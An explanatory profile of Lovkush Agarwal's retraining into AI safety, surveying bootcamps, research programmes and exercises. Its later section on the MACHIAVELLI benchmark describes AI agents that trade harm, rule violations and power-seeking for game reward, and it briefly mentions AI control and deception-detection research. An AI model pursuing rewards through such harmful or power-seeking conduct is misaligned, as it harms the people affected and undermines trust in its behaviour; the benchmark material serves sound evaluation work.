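# Lovkush Agarwal on moving into AI safety from another career

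## Agarwal's career and the published record

Lovkush Agarwal is a mathematician and former data scientist who retrained in AI safety, the research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, lists Agarwal on an undated page as a research manager in London, a role that gives technical guidance to the programme's researchers. Agarwal's case is useful to people considering a similar move because Agarwal changed career twice, the second time into a job supporting research rather than doing it.

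Agarwal studied pure mathematics from 2008 to 2016, taking an MMath (an undergraduate course that ends in a master's degree) and then a PhD. They lectured in mathematics from 2017 to 2020 and worked as a data scientist from 2021 to 2024. According to MATS, they first heard about existential risks from AI (risks to humanity's survival or long-term future) in the mid-2010s, but decided to change career only with the recent rise of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In 2024 and 2025 they took part in a series of training programmes and taught on several of them. People in the field call this stage of learning the knowledge and practical skills for a new field "upskilling". The data science job ended and the training began in 2024, but MATS gives no months, so it is unclear whether the two overlapped.

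Agarwal therefore moved into AI safety directly from data science. By 2024 they had held a doctorate for eight years and had done paid work with data for about three. A mathematician who comes straight from a university post would start with less practical experience, so Agarwal's dates may be a less reliable guide for them.

The earlier change, from lecturing to data science, is the better documented of the two. In early 2020 Agarwal decided to become a data scientist and, on the advice of the data scientist David Robinson, started a blog under their full name to record their learning. They began with small projects. In May Agarwal (2020) built a fraud detector by hand from a public dataset of credit card transactions. For each transaction, it counted how many features were closer to the fraudulent average than to the legitimate one. The detector had an AUC of 0.68, meaning it had a 68%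 chance of ranking a randomly chosen fraudulent transaction above a randomly chosen legitimate one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1.

Agarwal next wrote programs to play noughts and crosses and the board game Pentago, then built a neural network from scratch and trained a first model on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. By September, Agarwal (2020) was working through FastAI, an online course in deep learning, and had built an image classifier. It worked in the end, but they called the project "particularly frustrating". They also made their own demonstrations of gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network by adjusting its parameters step by step to reduce its errors. None of the blog's post titles concerns AI safety, but most technical work in the field builds on neural networks and gradient descent, which Agarwal had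 met about four years before the AI safety training began.

### Kinds of AI safety work

Most career guidance starts with technical research. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes the work as a spectrum from empirical to theoretical. Empirical researchers experiment on existing AI models to find risks and ways to reduce them. They might devise a test for a dangerous behaviour, run it on a current model, then try a change in training that should remove the behaviour. They spend most of the day on programming and machine learning engineering.

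Several research areas sit towards this end:

- Interpretability researchers study why AI systems do what they do. Mechanistic interpretability, the best-known branch, is the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour.
- Researchers on AI control look for ways to stop a powerful system from causing harm even if it is unsafe.
- Threat modelling includes evaluating whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as deception, and whether it would cause harm in practice.
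- Work on robustness aims to keep a network's behaviour stable when it meets inputs unlike those it has seen before.

Theoretical researchers reason about systems that may not exist yet. They look for a property that a safe algorithm ought to have, state it precisely, and either design algorithms that have it or find ways to check whether a given system does. Many spend much of their time proving theorems or building new mathematical frameworks, so theoretical research is the most obvious destination for a pure mathematician. But 80,000 Hours warns that there are fewer theoretical posts, especially for people who want to contribute to a project without leading it.

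Leading and contributing require different skills in empirical research too. A research lead proposes projects, manages a team and sets its direction, which takes a firm grasp of theory and good judgement about which questions are worth pursuing. Contributors carry out the research and need to be very good programmers. The vast majority of leads have a PhD, and 80,000 Hours adds that many technical research posts, though definitely not all, require one.

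Governance is the policy side of AI safety, covering the laws, regulatory tools and institutions for managing advanced AI. It involves less programming and more knowledge of how policy works. BlueDot, an organisation that runs introductory AI safety courses, offers a 25-hour governance course for technical professionals considering the switch and for people starting out or already working in policy. It recommends first taking its AI strategy course, which covers the incentives and risks in AI development and is open to people of all backgrounds. 80,000 Hours notes that governance work often benefits from technical training and that most people do not have it. In *My experience at ML4Good AI safety bootcamp*, an unnamed participant in a March 2024 bootcamp came to see governance, strategy and field building (work that helps the field grow, such as teaching) as strong alternatives to mechanistic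 interpretability.

Research management, the work Agarwal went into, supports other people's research. The job is unfamiliar enough that people receiving career advice asked one MATS research manager most weeks what it involved, according to that manager's *About my Job*, which is mainly about the London programme in 2025. *Advice for budding research managers/coaches after 6 months at MATS*, by an unnamed MATS research manager, describes the job more fully. By default, a MATS participant meets their mentor for 30 minutes a week, and they discuss only last week's research and what to do next. The research manager helps with nearly everything else, which can mean holding participants to their goals, sorting out a conflict with a colleague, planning a career or improving their sleep.

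The same writer thinks the essential requirement is wanting to help people and enjoying it. Knowledge of AI safety and project management skills can come later, and wanting to do research oneself is neither necessary nor a drawback. This is one practitioner's opinion, and the job varies. A research manager at the UK government's AI Security Institute does significantly different work, and the writer urges applicants to check what a post involves before committing. MATS puts more weight on the technical side when it describes Agarwal's role. It presents the role as guidance across several areas of research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

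### Skills a mathematician and data scientist brings

80,000 Hours says that anyone entering technical AI safety needs some coding, mathematics and deep learning. It suggests that beginners learn Python, the main programming language of machine learning, and take courses in linear algebra, calculus and probability. A mathematics graduate has usually studied all three, and a working data scientist normally knows Python or a similar language. Data scientists are also used to forming hypotheses, testing them on messy data and distrusting results that look too good. A person with Agarwal's background is therefore well past the beginner stage, but still some way short of what employers ask for.

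The most common gap is in engineering. A data scientist can do useful work with short scripts and standard libraries, without ever training a large neural network or maintaining a big shared codebase. The hiring tests that 80,000 Hours collects are much more demanding. Google DeepMind's safety team said, as a rough test for research engineers, that anyone who shared the team's interests and could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours would probably get an interview. Reproducing a paper means rebuilding its experiment from the published text and code. At 40 hours a week, 300 hours is seven or eight weeks of full-time work, and someone with a job could need most of a year of evenings. A hiring manager at Anthropic gave a different test, which was whether someone could write a complex new feature for a major machine learning library, or fix a very serious bug in one,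 within a few weeks.

Parts of this guidance date from 2023, and coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs largely by themselves) have improved a great deal since. The research manager who wrote *Advice for budding research managers/coaches* dislikes research infrastructure work and finds Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, "almost good enough" to let them ignore it. If that holds for other people, newcomers may no longer need to write every line of a reproduction themselves. They would still need to understand what the experiment was meant to test and notice when the code tested something else. A background in mathematics and statistics is good preparation for that.

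The gap is different for theoretical work. 80,000 Hours treats being able to get into a top-ten doctoral programme in mathematics or theoretical computer science as a decent sign of fit. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does theoretical work, was open to people with no research background. It looked for creativity, experience of proving theorems or designing algorithms, broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science, and a good deal of prior thought about the alignment problem. A pure mathematician may already have the experience and the broad knowledge, but a mathematics degree does not supply the prior thought about alignment, which takes reading and argument.

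People who want to become research leads need the longest preparation. 80,000 Hours estimates that an applicant to a top-twenty machine learning PhD programme would probably need something like a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference. Someone with a doctorate in another subject has shown that they can finish a long piece of research, but has no publication record in machine learning. The guide gives a correspondingly wide range for retraining time. Exceptionally talented people have moved from other quantitative fields in less than a year, while others may need several years.

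*New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that 13 people with an average of 15 years' professional experience, in fields such as technology, policy and law, described entering AI safety as their most complicated career transition. The sample is small, and people who found the change easy may have had less reason to talk about it.

Competition explains some of the difficulty. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* estimates that between 1,100 and a few thousand people work on existential risks from AI, which is few for a field that now attracts so much interest. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity* in Transformer, a publication that covers AI. Yet research managers were in high demand at MATS when *Advice for budding research managers/coaches*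 appeared, and 80,000 Hours says a shortage of managers makes technical research jobs hard to get. 80,000 Hours may mean people who lead research teams, so these may be different shortages. Both still suggest that someone who likes working with people should look beyond research posts before concluding that the field is full.

Agarwal's three years of lecturing look more relevant to research management than to engineering or theory. Explaining technical material to people at different levels is close to what a research manager does every week, while teaching counts for little in the hiring tests for engineers and theorists. There is no record of whether MATS gave the lecturing any weight when it hired Agarwal.

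### What Agarwal has published

Little of the material that gives Agarwal's full name is about learning AI safety. The longest piece of writing is the blog, which covers Agarwal's earlier retraining in data science. The main evidence for the later period comes from AI Safety Camp, a three-month online programme in which teams work on chosen projects. Its organisers named Agarwal as the lead of a project to adapt an automated research tool for AI safety, and published a short summary of the team's work after the camp. The two posts are good evidence that Agarwal led the project, but they come from the organisers and don't describe how Agarwal learned to do the work. On Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, Agarwal uses the description "Aspiring AI Safety Research and rationalist". Their comment there is about a tool for collective action, not retraining.

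Two of the pages are on LessWrong and the EA Forum, public discussion sites where people in AI safety post research, advice and accounts of training programmes.

| Page | Date | Site | Basis for attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog by Agarwal | From 2020 | Personal website | Written under full name |
| *AI Safety Camp 10*, by AI Safety Camp | Late 2024 | EA Forum | Full name given as project lead |
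| *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs*, by AI Safety Camp | 2025 | LessWrong | Full name listed first in the team |
| Profile of Agarwal | Undated | Manifund | Full name on the profile |
| Staff profile by MATS | Undated | MATS website | Full name on the profile |

The EA Forum also has a profile under the single name Lovkush. The first name alone is not enough to show that the profile is Agarwal's, and the comments at the top of it do not discuss retraining.

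None of the pages in the table is a first-person account of upskilling in AI safety. Agarwal does not explain on any of these pages why they chose one programme over another or how they supported themselves while training.

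## Starting out and the ML4Good bootcamp of March 2024

ML4Good is a free residential bootcamp of about ten days that introduces AI safety. Agarwal took part in it in 2024 or 2025 and also helped to teach it, according to the MATS staff profile *Lovkush Agarwal*. The profile doesn't give exact dates or places for either role. Several participants in the 2024 camps published reports, mostly on LessWrong. None of the reports names Agarwal as its author, so they are evidence about the camp but not about Agarwal's own time there.

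### From a first course to a bootcamp

The unnamed participant who left the March 2024 camp with a higher opinion of governance work had first considered AI safety at the end of 2021, when they filled in a career planning template from 80,000 Hours and technical AI safety came out as a good fit. In early 2022 they took AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory reading and discussion course that BlueDot later ran. They felt defeatist by the end of the course and stopped engaging with the subject.

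Agarwal's motivation returned in 2023, which they thought was probably due to the rush of developments around ChatGPT and other language models. They began to study in their spare time but made slow progress, so they applied to ML4Good to learn faster. They particularly wanted practical experience with mechanistic interpretability and with transformers, the type of neural network behind most chatbots.

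The template had given this person a direction, and the course had given them an overview of the field, but they did little with either for about a year. One case is not enough to blame the course, and two people who later attended ML4Good had used the same material without reporting any discouragement. One, a student near the end of a two-year AI programme, wrote *Experience Report ML4Good AI Safety Bootcamp* about the same March camp. The student had read the curricula of the introductory course and the more advanced Alignment 201, and already knew many of the camp's technical topics. The other was a software engineer who wrote *ML4Good AI Safety Bootcamp Experience Report* about the UK camp of September 2024. They had taken the introductory course during about two years of following AI safety as a hobby.

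The student applied because they wanted to practise PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, and knew they would not set aside the time at home. The software engineer wanted to learn technical material in a group. Both also hoped to meet other people interested in AI safety, which is hard to do by reading.

A newcomer can start without taking a course. Some of the March participants had never heard of the alignment problem, and the software engineer thought the camp suited people who were completely new to AI safety. But ML4Good rejects most applicants, while the student read the course material without joining a course. Reading is therefore the more dependable first step, even if it does less to keep people going.

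### Ten days in Blackpool

The March camp ran from 28 March to 7 April 2024 at CEEALAR, a residential centre in Blackpool that people in the field call the EA Hotel. EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Participants paid nothing for teaching, accommodation or the meals provided, and some had help with travel costs. They ranged from undergraduates to people with years of postdoctoral research, and most came from Europe.

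The student's report divides the syllabus into technical topics, strategy and governance. The technical topics included transformers, interpretability, methods for training a network and adversarial attacks, which are inputs built to make a model fail. Participants also studied reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and a variant that derives the rewards from people's judgements of a model's answers. The strategy sessions covered the capabilities and risks of AI, the main research agendas and career planning. Governance included international policy, model evaluation and compute governance, which means regulating AI through the computing power it needs.

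Activities filled most days from 9am to 9pm, with breaks. By September the organisers had cut the day to end at 7.30pm. The student and the software engineer each set out a typical day, and the hours break down as follows:

| Activity | March 2024 | September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Lectures | 1 h 20 min | 3 h |
| Coding notebooks | 1 h 30 min | 1 h 30 min |
| Workshops and discussions | 1 h | 4 h |
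| Group projects and presentations | 6 h | None on a typical day |
| Total | 9 h 50 min | 8 h 30 min |

These figures come from two people's sketches, so the exact numbers matter less than the pattern. In March, participants spent nearly half the working day in small groups on something like a literature review, and presented the result after dinner. The September participants had more lectures and discussion, and spent the last day and a half on a project of their choice. Coding took an hour and a half at both camps.

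Participants coded in Jupyter notebooks, which combine explanation with code that the reader can run and change. ML for Good's collection of notebooks, *ML4G 2.0*, is for beginners in machine learning, though the organisers call the programme "quite ambitious". One exercise is an adversarial attack, which uses a network's gradients to work out how to alter an image so that the network misclassifies it. Another uses Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a network's answer. A third is about induction heads, components of a transformer that detect when a sequence has begun to repeat and predict that it will continue as before.

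At the 2024 camp in Germany, participants also had to build GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, from scratch, writing the code for each part of the transformer instead of loading a finished model from a library. *Reflections on ML4Good*, written by a participant, calls the exercise "terrifying sounding", but the participant left the lecture on transformers sure that they could explain the idea to a mathematics undergraduate. About half of the camp was spent on technical content, which the organisers selected from ARENA, a more technical programme.

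The teachers at the March camp specialised in different areas, including interpretability and governance, and answered questions one to one. They did not emphasise their own opinions in discussions. Much of the programme was about what to do next. Participants came up with ideas they might pursue after the camp and refined them with feedback. In September they also set goals, discussed their careers one to one with staff and committed to specific actions afterwards.

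Some sessions taught ways of thinking. The software engineer mentions two that an earlier participant had singled out. In "Murphyjitsu", a person imagines that their plan has failed, asks what the most likely cause was, and changes the plan to prevent it. In "Hamming questions", named after the mathematician Richard Hamming, a person asks what the most important problems in a field are and why they are not working on them. The software engineer liked reasoning from first principles best, and thought practising such habits mattered much more than hearing about them.

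### What participants valued and criticised

The unnamed participant in the March camp strongly recommended it. They thought it gave people the knowledge, experience and structure to take their first steps in AI safety. They also expected the intensity of the ten days to teach participants a lot about themselves and to start lifelong friendships. They suggested three improvements to the organisers, who agreed that all three were worth making. The participant's own next steps were still vague when they wrote the report.

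Participants in the other 2024 camps also valued the people they met. The student had not expected to make friends, but met many people they hoped to see again or work with. At the September camp, participants who knew a topic explained it to those who did not. The Germany participant had not expected the chance for focused reflection to be the most valuable part, but it was, with friendships a close second. Such contacts are probably most valuable to people changing careers, who may know nobody in the field.

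There was less agreement about the technical level. The Germany participant kept asking for more technical content in the feedback forms. The software engineer suspected that some of the September sessions were already too technical for some people, and suggested running basic and advanced lectures at the same time. The student had worried about learning little new. The teachers encouraged the student to use the familiar sessions for something harder, such as criticising papers or practising with einops, a library for rearranging the arrays of numbers inside a neural network. The student counted this among the reasons the camp had been worth the time.

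The *ML4Good Germany Camp 2024* report describes a group of 25, ranging from students to researchers and serial entrepreneurs, with five teaching assistants. Participants liked this variety, but it is part of the difficulty, because no single lecture can be at the right level for all of them. The organisers deal with this partly through the notebooks, some of which come in normal and hard versions, and partly through individual help. Someone with Agarwal's earlier practice in neural networks would probably find the sessions on training easy and get more from those on transformers and governance.

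The student changed their mind most about governance. Before the camp they had thought it important but had never engaged with it because they considered their background too technical. The teachers argued that governance needs more technical expertise and gave examples of how to contribute, from research that supports policymakers to teaching the technology to people who work on policy. The student left with several ideas for learning more. The unnamed participant's view had shifted the same way, but both heard the same teachers in the same week, so their agreement is better evidence that the March sessions argued the case well than that governance would suit a given newcomer.

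The student found that the long days often made later sessions less productive, and advised keeping a day or two free after the bootcamp to recover. They also thought the intensity had brought the group closer together. The shorter days in September do not seem to have harmed the atmosphere. The software engineer describes evenings of music and games and a cold swim in the sea, though their main complaint about the setting was that it was in Blackpool.

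None of the participants thought that ten days could make someone a researcher. The Germany participant wrote that nobody would become an expert in technical AI safety in that time, "or frankly even remotely competent". Ten days on the March timetable come to about 98 hours, with only 15 for coding notebooks. This supports the participants' view, since Google DeepMind's hiring test allowed a few hundred hours for a single paper.

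The software engineer concluded that the camp is better for people who do not yet know which part of AI safety to work on. Someone already set on mechanistic interpretability would spend 95% of the camp on other topics, and should look elsewhere if they mainly want to get much better at it. The engineer still recommended the camp to people who had chosen a specialism, as a way to see the rest of the field and check their choice.

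All of these reports are favourable, but there are reasons to discount them a little. The writers had all wanted to go, won a place and paid nothing. The software engineer wrote theirs in a writing group that came out of a camp exercise in committing to future actions. Disappointed participants may have been less inclined to write. Most of the reports also date from soon after a camp, when the friendships were new and nobody could know whether the plans would last. They are therefore more reliable about the timetable and teaching than about whether the camp changes careers.

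The unnamed participant's post persuaded at least one reader to apply. In a comment on LessWrong, this reader said they had been unsure about applying before they read it, and had just attended the 2025 camp in France. They found the post still accurate, although the organisers had updated the curriculum and dealt with some of the suggested improvements. They had made many contacts and left with a specific, step-by-step plan for contributing to AI safety, which they had lacked before. This was a better result than the unnamed participant's vague next steps. The camp's career planning may have improved in the intervening year, or the reader may have arrived with clearer aims.

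### Selection and changes since 2024

ML4Good began in 2022, when its founder was testing ways to get people involved in AI safety for the long term. According to one of its organisers, the founder also tried hackathons, talks and online courses, and found that a bootcamp was the most cost-effective way to get people to commit to full-time work. The organiser gave no figures, so it is hard to tell how large the advantage was or how many participants went on to full-time jobs.

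The same organiser estimated that each round gets about 130 to 150 applications, depending on the region. About 40 applicants get an interview and about 20 get a place, or roughly one in seven of those who apply. ML4Good used to select on a written form alone, but added the interview because language models had made written applications harder to judge and motivation easy to fake. The interview takes about 15 minutes and has three or four questions. Technical background counts, but motivation and future plans count for more. An applicant with a doctorate and several years of data science would therefore do better to work out beforehand what they want to do after the camp than to rely on their background.

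Successful applicants agree to do 10 to 20 hours of preparation. The software engineer thought the organisers should check people's progress on this, and wanted more practical exercises in PyTorch and less theory. Travel support is limited to €180 per person. A camp costs ML4Good an average of about €30,000, or €1,500 for each of 20 participants, and staff are the largest expense. The organiser thinks two experienced teaching assistants can manage a group of that size, but two new ones would struggle.

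The first camps were mainly for students at the founder's university. The organisers now also look for people with work experience, partly because they now expect advanced AI to arrive sooner and want participants who can contribute without going through several more programmes. They also find it easier to place people in jobs when not everyone comes from a university. This favours mid-career people, although many of them will find it harder than a student would to take ten days off.

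ML4Good has also added governance camps, which take about 40% of their material from the technical curriculum. In *ML4Good West and Central Europe*, a call for applications to two of the general camps, the organisers still ask for some coding experience. The governance camps are open to a wider range of people. *Experience Report ML4Good AI Governance Bootcamp Lyon May* is by a mid-career professional who had experience in project management but not in machine learning. They knew about AI safety mostly from books, articles and podcasts, and wanted to find out whether the arguments about AI risk held up among people who thought seriously about them.

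The programme has grown quickly for an organisation that, by the organiser's count, had two full-time staff and was running 12 camps a year. In September 2025 it held a nine-day camp in Singapore, which one participant believed was its first in Asia. It has put much less into supporting participants after the camps. Apart from surveys, they get occasional meetups at conferences and some updates, so they largely have to find their next programme or project themselves.

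## Practice after a first bootcamp: programmes, code and teaching

A bootcamp such as ML4Good gives people an overview of AI safety and some idea of what to do next, but not much practice. MATS lists four other programmes that Agarwal took part in during 2024 and 2025: SPAR, AI Safety Camp, ARENA and Algoverse. These are examples, so there may have been more, and MATS does not say in which order Agarwal took them. Only AI Safety Camp, which ran from January to April 2025, has a public project under Agarwal's name.

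### Learning on a research project

SPAR places people in research teams mentored by an experienced researcher. According to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, most projects lead to a published paper or a preprint (a paper posted online before peer review) with participants as co-authors. Teams can also present their work at a demo day attended by researchers from organisations such as METR and Redwood. Anyone can post a preprint, so the number of papers is weak evidence of their quality, but co-authorship would give a career changer a first publication in machine learning. Algoverse participants also do research with mentors. MATS does not name Agarwal's project at SPAR or Algoverse.

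At AI Safety Camp, by contrast, project leads propose their own projects. Prospective leads need an idea and some research experience, and the camp helps those it accepts turn the idea into a plan. They then read applications to join their projects, choose their teams and guide the work.

Team members can apply to several AI Safety Camp projects but join only one, and they commit at least 10 hours a week to it. When the camp let people join more than one team, they usually ran out of time and dropped out of one. Ten hours a week over the three-month camp comes to about 130 hours on one project, a third more than the March 2024 ML4Good timetable. The hours are spread out enough to fit around a job.

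AI Safety Camp's organisers describe it as mainly a way of learning by doing. In a funding appeal for the 2026 camp, they planned stipends of $1,500 for leads and $1,000 for team members who said the money would help their work. A team member working the minimum hours would receive less than $8 an hour, which helps with costs but does not replace a salary.

In another appeal, AI Safety Camp reported that projects begun at the camp had later received $1.4 million in grants. It also listed several papers, including one on goal misgeneralization, which happens when an AI system learns a different goal from the one its developers intended. The organisers picked these successes to present to possible donors, so they don't show what a typical team achieves.

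*Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, a 2022 post, draws on interviews with a sample of participants and mentors about what they got from the camp. Before the interviews, the writer's rough guess was that the camp's value was 35% signalling (showing other people that you are capable), 25% research and 15% learning. Afterwards, it was 35% testing whether the work suited people, 30% signalling and 15% research. The guess changed because participants often valued what they had learned about themselves more than what they had learned about AI. Some decided that alignment research was not for them, which the writer also counted as a success.

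The interviews also suggested that mentors mattered less than the writer had expected. Most mentors could not spare many hours, so participants made the decisions themselves. *How to upskill in AI Safety after AGISF*, an older post about what to do after the introductory course AGI Safety Fundamentals, is more favourable to mentoring. It ranks any study with a mentor above study without one, and puts studying alone far below everything else. But its writer is unsure how much mentoring adds beyond working with other enthusiastic people, especially in engineering. The disagreement may depend on how much time a mentor has. Both posts support working with other people, and someone choosing a project could ask how often they would meet its lead.

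### Agarwal's AI Safety Scientist project

Agarwal's project at the camp was called "AI Safety Scientist". Agarwal planned to adapt the AI Scientist, which the Japanese company Sakana had published in August 2024. Sakana had linked several tools built on language models to carry out a machine learning project from first idea to written paper. AI Safety Camp described the results as weak graduate-level research at about $15 a paper.

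Agarwal led a team with five other members: Perusha Moodley, Xen Wing, Kwan Sean Lee, Fabio Marinello and Jonah Dykhuizen. They began by studying how the first version of Sakana's system worked. According to AI Safety Camp, they later split into three smaller teams. One worked on automating model evaluations and another on AI control.

The third team worked on a steering vector template for Sakana's AI Scientist. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction, such as towards honesty. A template gives the AI Scientist starting code for running its own experiments on a topic.

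According to the published summary, the team aimed to learn about automated research and try to automate some safety research. The summary mentions no results or paper. Another team at the same camp submitted a paper to a major AI conference after finding that GPT-2 relies heavily on punctuation marks in several of its layers. A third submitted work on detecting deception in language models to a workshop after about six weeks.

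Part of the difference may be in how the teams divided their time. Six people in three groups averages two per topic, or about 20 hours of work a week on each at the minimum commitment. They had also spent the early weeks studying the system, which left little time to produce a finding. The project was probably more useful as practice for the lead, who needed many of the skills of a research manager to choose a team, divide up an open-ended problem and keep several pieces of work going.

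### Coding exercises at ARENA and ARBOx

ARENA teaches through prepared exercises. The most recent course lasted five weeks, from 25 May to 26 June 2026, at the London Initiative for Safe AI. ARENA aims to find strong participants, improve their machine learning skills, introduce them to people in AI safety and speed up their move into the field. The 26 people who attended in person gave it an average of 8.8 out of 10 for enjoyment, which is a good sign but doesn't show how much they learned.

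ARENA participants work through coding notebooks in pairs, with teaching assistants nearby. A typical day runs from 10am to 6pm and begins with a lecture. The first week covers building neural networks in PyTorch and writing their training loops. Later parts cover mechanistic interpretability, reinforcement learning and evaluations. Many notebooks contain more than anyone could finish in a day, so ARENA advises people to skip some exercises or look at the solutions.

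ARBOx is a two-week version that a student group, the Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI), runs in Oxford. OAISI's *Apply for ARBOx4 deadline May 8th* (2026) advertised a full-time course from 28 June to 10 July. For the second course, in 2025, OAISI asked for basic knowledge of linear algebra, Python and AI safety, and preferred people who did not yet know mechanistic interpretability. Participants built a small version of GPT-2 from scratch and reproduced one or two papers. They spent the first week mostly on transformers and interpretability, then two days on reinforcement learning and three on a project.

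*A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, by an unnamed participant, argues that exercises like these train the wrong skills. Each exercise is small and has a correct answer, which prewritten tests check. Researchers have to decide which experiment to run, set up the computing it needs and judge whether the result means anything. The proposal is to make the notebooks an entry requirement and replace the course with four week-long research projects. An optional week beforehand would cover practical matters such as estimating how much computing an experiment needs and using coding agents.

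The writer also suspects that ARENA does more to identify good people than to improve them. Many participants had done AI safety research before they arrived. At least four people from the much shorter ARBOx had won places on competitive fellowships, but the writer's hunch was that they would have had a very good chance of winning them without ARBOx.

One of ARENA's organisers replied that this was weak evidence. If people do well after a short course with a similar syllabus, the syllabus may be what helped them. The organiser also had unpublished data on applicants close to the admission threshold, which suggested that attending made a difference, but accepted that the cause could be the programme's reputation rather than its teaching.

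An ARBOx organiser reported that survey participants gave an average of 9.15 out of 10 to the statement that the course had helped them develop technical skills, well above their scores for statements about signalling. Of the 19 people who answered a question about length, 14 were happy with two weeks and five wanted longer. The organiser warned that answers given at the end of a course can mislead, and was running a follow-up after six months.

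One person who had completed both ARENA and MATS agreed with much of the criticism. They thought the most valuable material would fit into a week, and did not feel that solving the exercises had made them much better at research, though they gained confidence and useful friendships. They also thought coding agents could now handle many of the details that fill the notebooks.

The strongest objection to the proposal is practical. Another commenter calculated that someone who did one notebook every two weeks would need most of a year to qualify. The proposal's writer replied that people could get most of the benefit from a selection of the notebooks, without finishing each one. But ARENA's organiser said that people generally struggle to work through the material alone. If so, the new course would lose many of the people who most need ARENA, including good programmers with full-time jobs. Several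 commenters therefore wanted the research weeks to follow ARENA instead of replacing it.

The writer and the organiser agreed that it was hard to say what the same people would gain from four weeks of short research projects. Nobody had measured this. The exercises look like the safer choice for a newcomer who has never trained a neural network. Someone who has already built and trained several, as Agarwal had by 2020, has a better case for taking a short course and then doing a project.

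### Reproducing a paper: the MACHIAVELLI benchmark

Reproducing a paper falls between doing an exercise and doing original research. The question and the published answer already exist, but nobody has broken the work into steps or written tests for each one. *How ARENA course material gets made* describes ARENA's teaching material starting the same way, with the writer reproducing a result until they understand it and only then turning it into exercises. Participants therefore begin after someone else has done much of the difficult work.

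The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, published in 2023, is a good example of what a reproduction can uncover. It tests whether AI agents behave unethically when they pursue a goal. The agents play text games, choosing what a character does next and earning points for reaching certain achievements. Labels on the scenes record the harm an agent does, including violations such as killing or stealing, damage to people's wellbeing and the pursuit of power. A language model wrote the labels, and the researchers checked a sample against human judgements.

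The full collection has 134 games. The 2023 paper reported three main findings:

- There was some tension between earning rewards and behaving ethically.
- An agent trained to earn rewards behaved less ethically than one that chose at random.
- Agents built on language models could improve on the random agent in both reward and behaviour.

An unnamed reader who wanted to reproduce the benchmark studied the paper and its code and raised two objections, one of them about the choice of games. The main results covered only 30 of the 134 games, and the researchers had picked ones in which points and harm tended to rise together. The paper did not fully explain how they chose them, and the reader could find only a fixed list in the code.

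This selection could produce the first finding by itself. Even if reward and harm were unrelated overall and rose together in some games only by chance, anyone who picked out those games would find a conflict between earning reward and avoiding harm. The second finding has the same weakness, because the researchers chose games where reward-seeking agents had behaved badly and then reported that such an agent behaved badly. The researchers also called the 30 games a "test set", which normally means data kept back from training, but the agent trained on the same games that produced its score.

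There is a reasonable case for using these games, since a test of whether an agent resists temptation needs situations that reward bad behaviour. Results from the 30 games can show how agents act in those situations, but not how often the pursuit of reward leads to harm across all 134 games.

The other objection was that the agents had very different amounts of practice. The reward-trained agent used reinforcement learning and practised each game for 50,000 steps. A game lasts about 100 steps, so the number of complete plays is:

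50,000 ÷ 100 = 500

The reader thought the true figure might be much higher. The code appeared to run 16 copies of a game at once, with 50,000 steps in each:

16 × 50,000 ÷ 100 = 8,000

The language model had not trained on the games, and it saw only the current scene, with no record of earlier events. A difference between the two agents could therefore come from practice or memory rather than from anything about reinforcement learning or language models. This objection does not apply to the comparison between the language model and the random agent, since neither had trained on the games, but that comparison still depends on the choice of 30 games.

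A later version of the benchmark supports parts of both objections. A developer rebuilt it for Inspect, an open-source framework that the UK's AI Security Institute helped develop for testing AI models. Inspect Evals' *MACHIAVELLI* describes a benchmark of 30 games and notes that its prompts contain no history. It does not show whether the original agent played each game 500 or 8,000 times, because it tests language models and does not repeat the agent's training.

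The listing includes results from June 2026 for three models. A random agent would score 100 on every measure. Higher scores are better for achievements, and lower scores are better for the other three.

| Model | Achievements | Power | Harm to wellbeing | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 134.40 | 98.99 | 101.64 | 92.14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.61 | 94.40 | 90.62 | 94.95 |
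| Qwen3-4B | 121.84 | 101.09 | 100.00 | 93.47 |

None of the three did better than the random agent on every measure. Sonnet earned the most points and committed the fewest violations, but did slightly more harm to wellbeing than the random agent. Haiku did less harm of every kind than the random agent but earned fewer points. The developer ran each game only once per model, so differences of one or two points may be due to chance. The results are also a poor guide to how these models would behave if they could remember the game.

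The developer also found that when a model failed to give a valid choice, the original program picked one at random, which the paper did not seem to mention. A model that often ignored the instructions would therefore look more like the random agent, whatever its ethics. The original code lacked type hints, notes that tell programmers what kind of data each part of a program expects. The developer used Claude to work out many of these from the game files, which made the rest of the program easier to follow.

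The exercise trains people to compare a paper's claims with its code and to work out what a number measures. The main calculation needs only division, but they have to notice that the number of plays matters and find the settings that determine it.

Reproducing a paper is worse preparation for choosing a research question, because the original researchers have already chosen it. It also gives little practice in deciding when to abandon an idea, which team projects at SPAR or AI Safety Camp are more likely to provide. Finding a flaw does not show what the correct result would be, which would require running the agents on all 134 games and giving them comparable practice.

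### Teaching on the programmes

Agarwal also worked as a teaching assistant at ML4Good, ARBOx, BlueDot and ARENA, according to his MATS staff profile. The profile does not give the number of courses or their topics.

At ARENA and ARBOx, assistants mostly help people who are stuck on code or on the idea behind it. They have to find the mistake in someone else's program, then decide how much to leave the person to work out. ML4Good mixes this with discussions of strategy and careers. BlueDot's introductory courses rely more on reading and discussion, so an assistant there needs to keep arguments clear and draw in quieter people.

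Participants in the discussion of *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* disagreed about how long programmes will need teaching assistants. The proposal's writer wanted to do without them, partly because language models are getting better at explaining things. ARENA's organiser thought research projects would need more assistants, at least if beginners were to take part. Another commenter expected participants to lose hours to software problems or get stuck with no idea what to try next.

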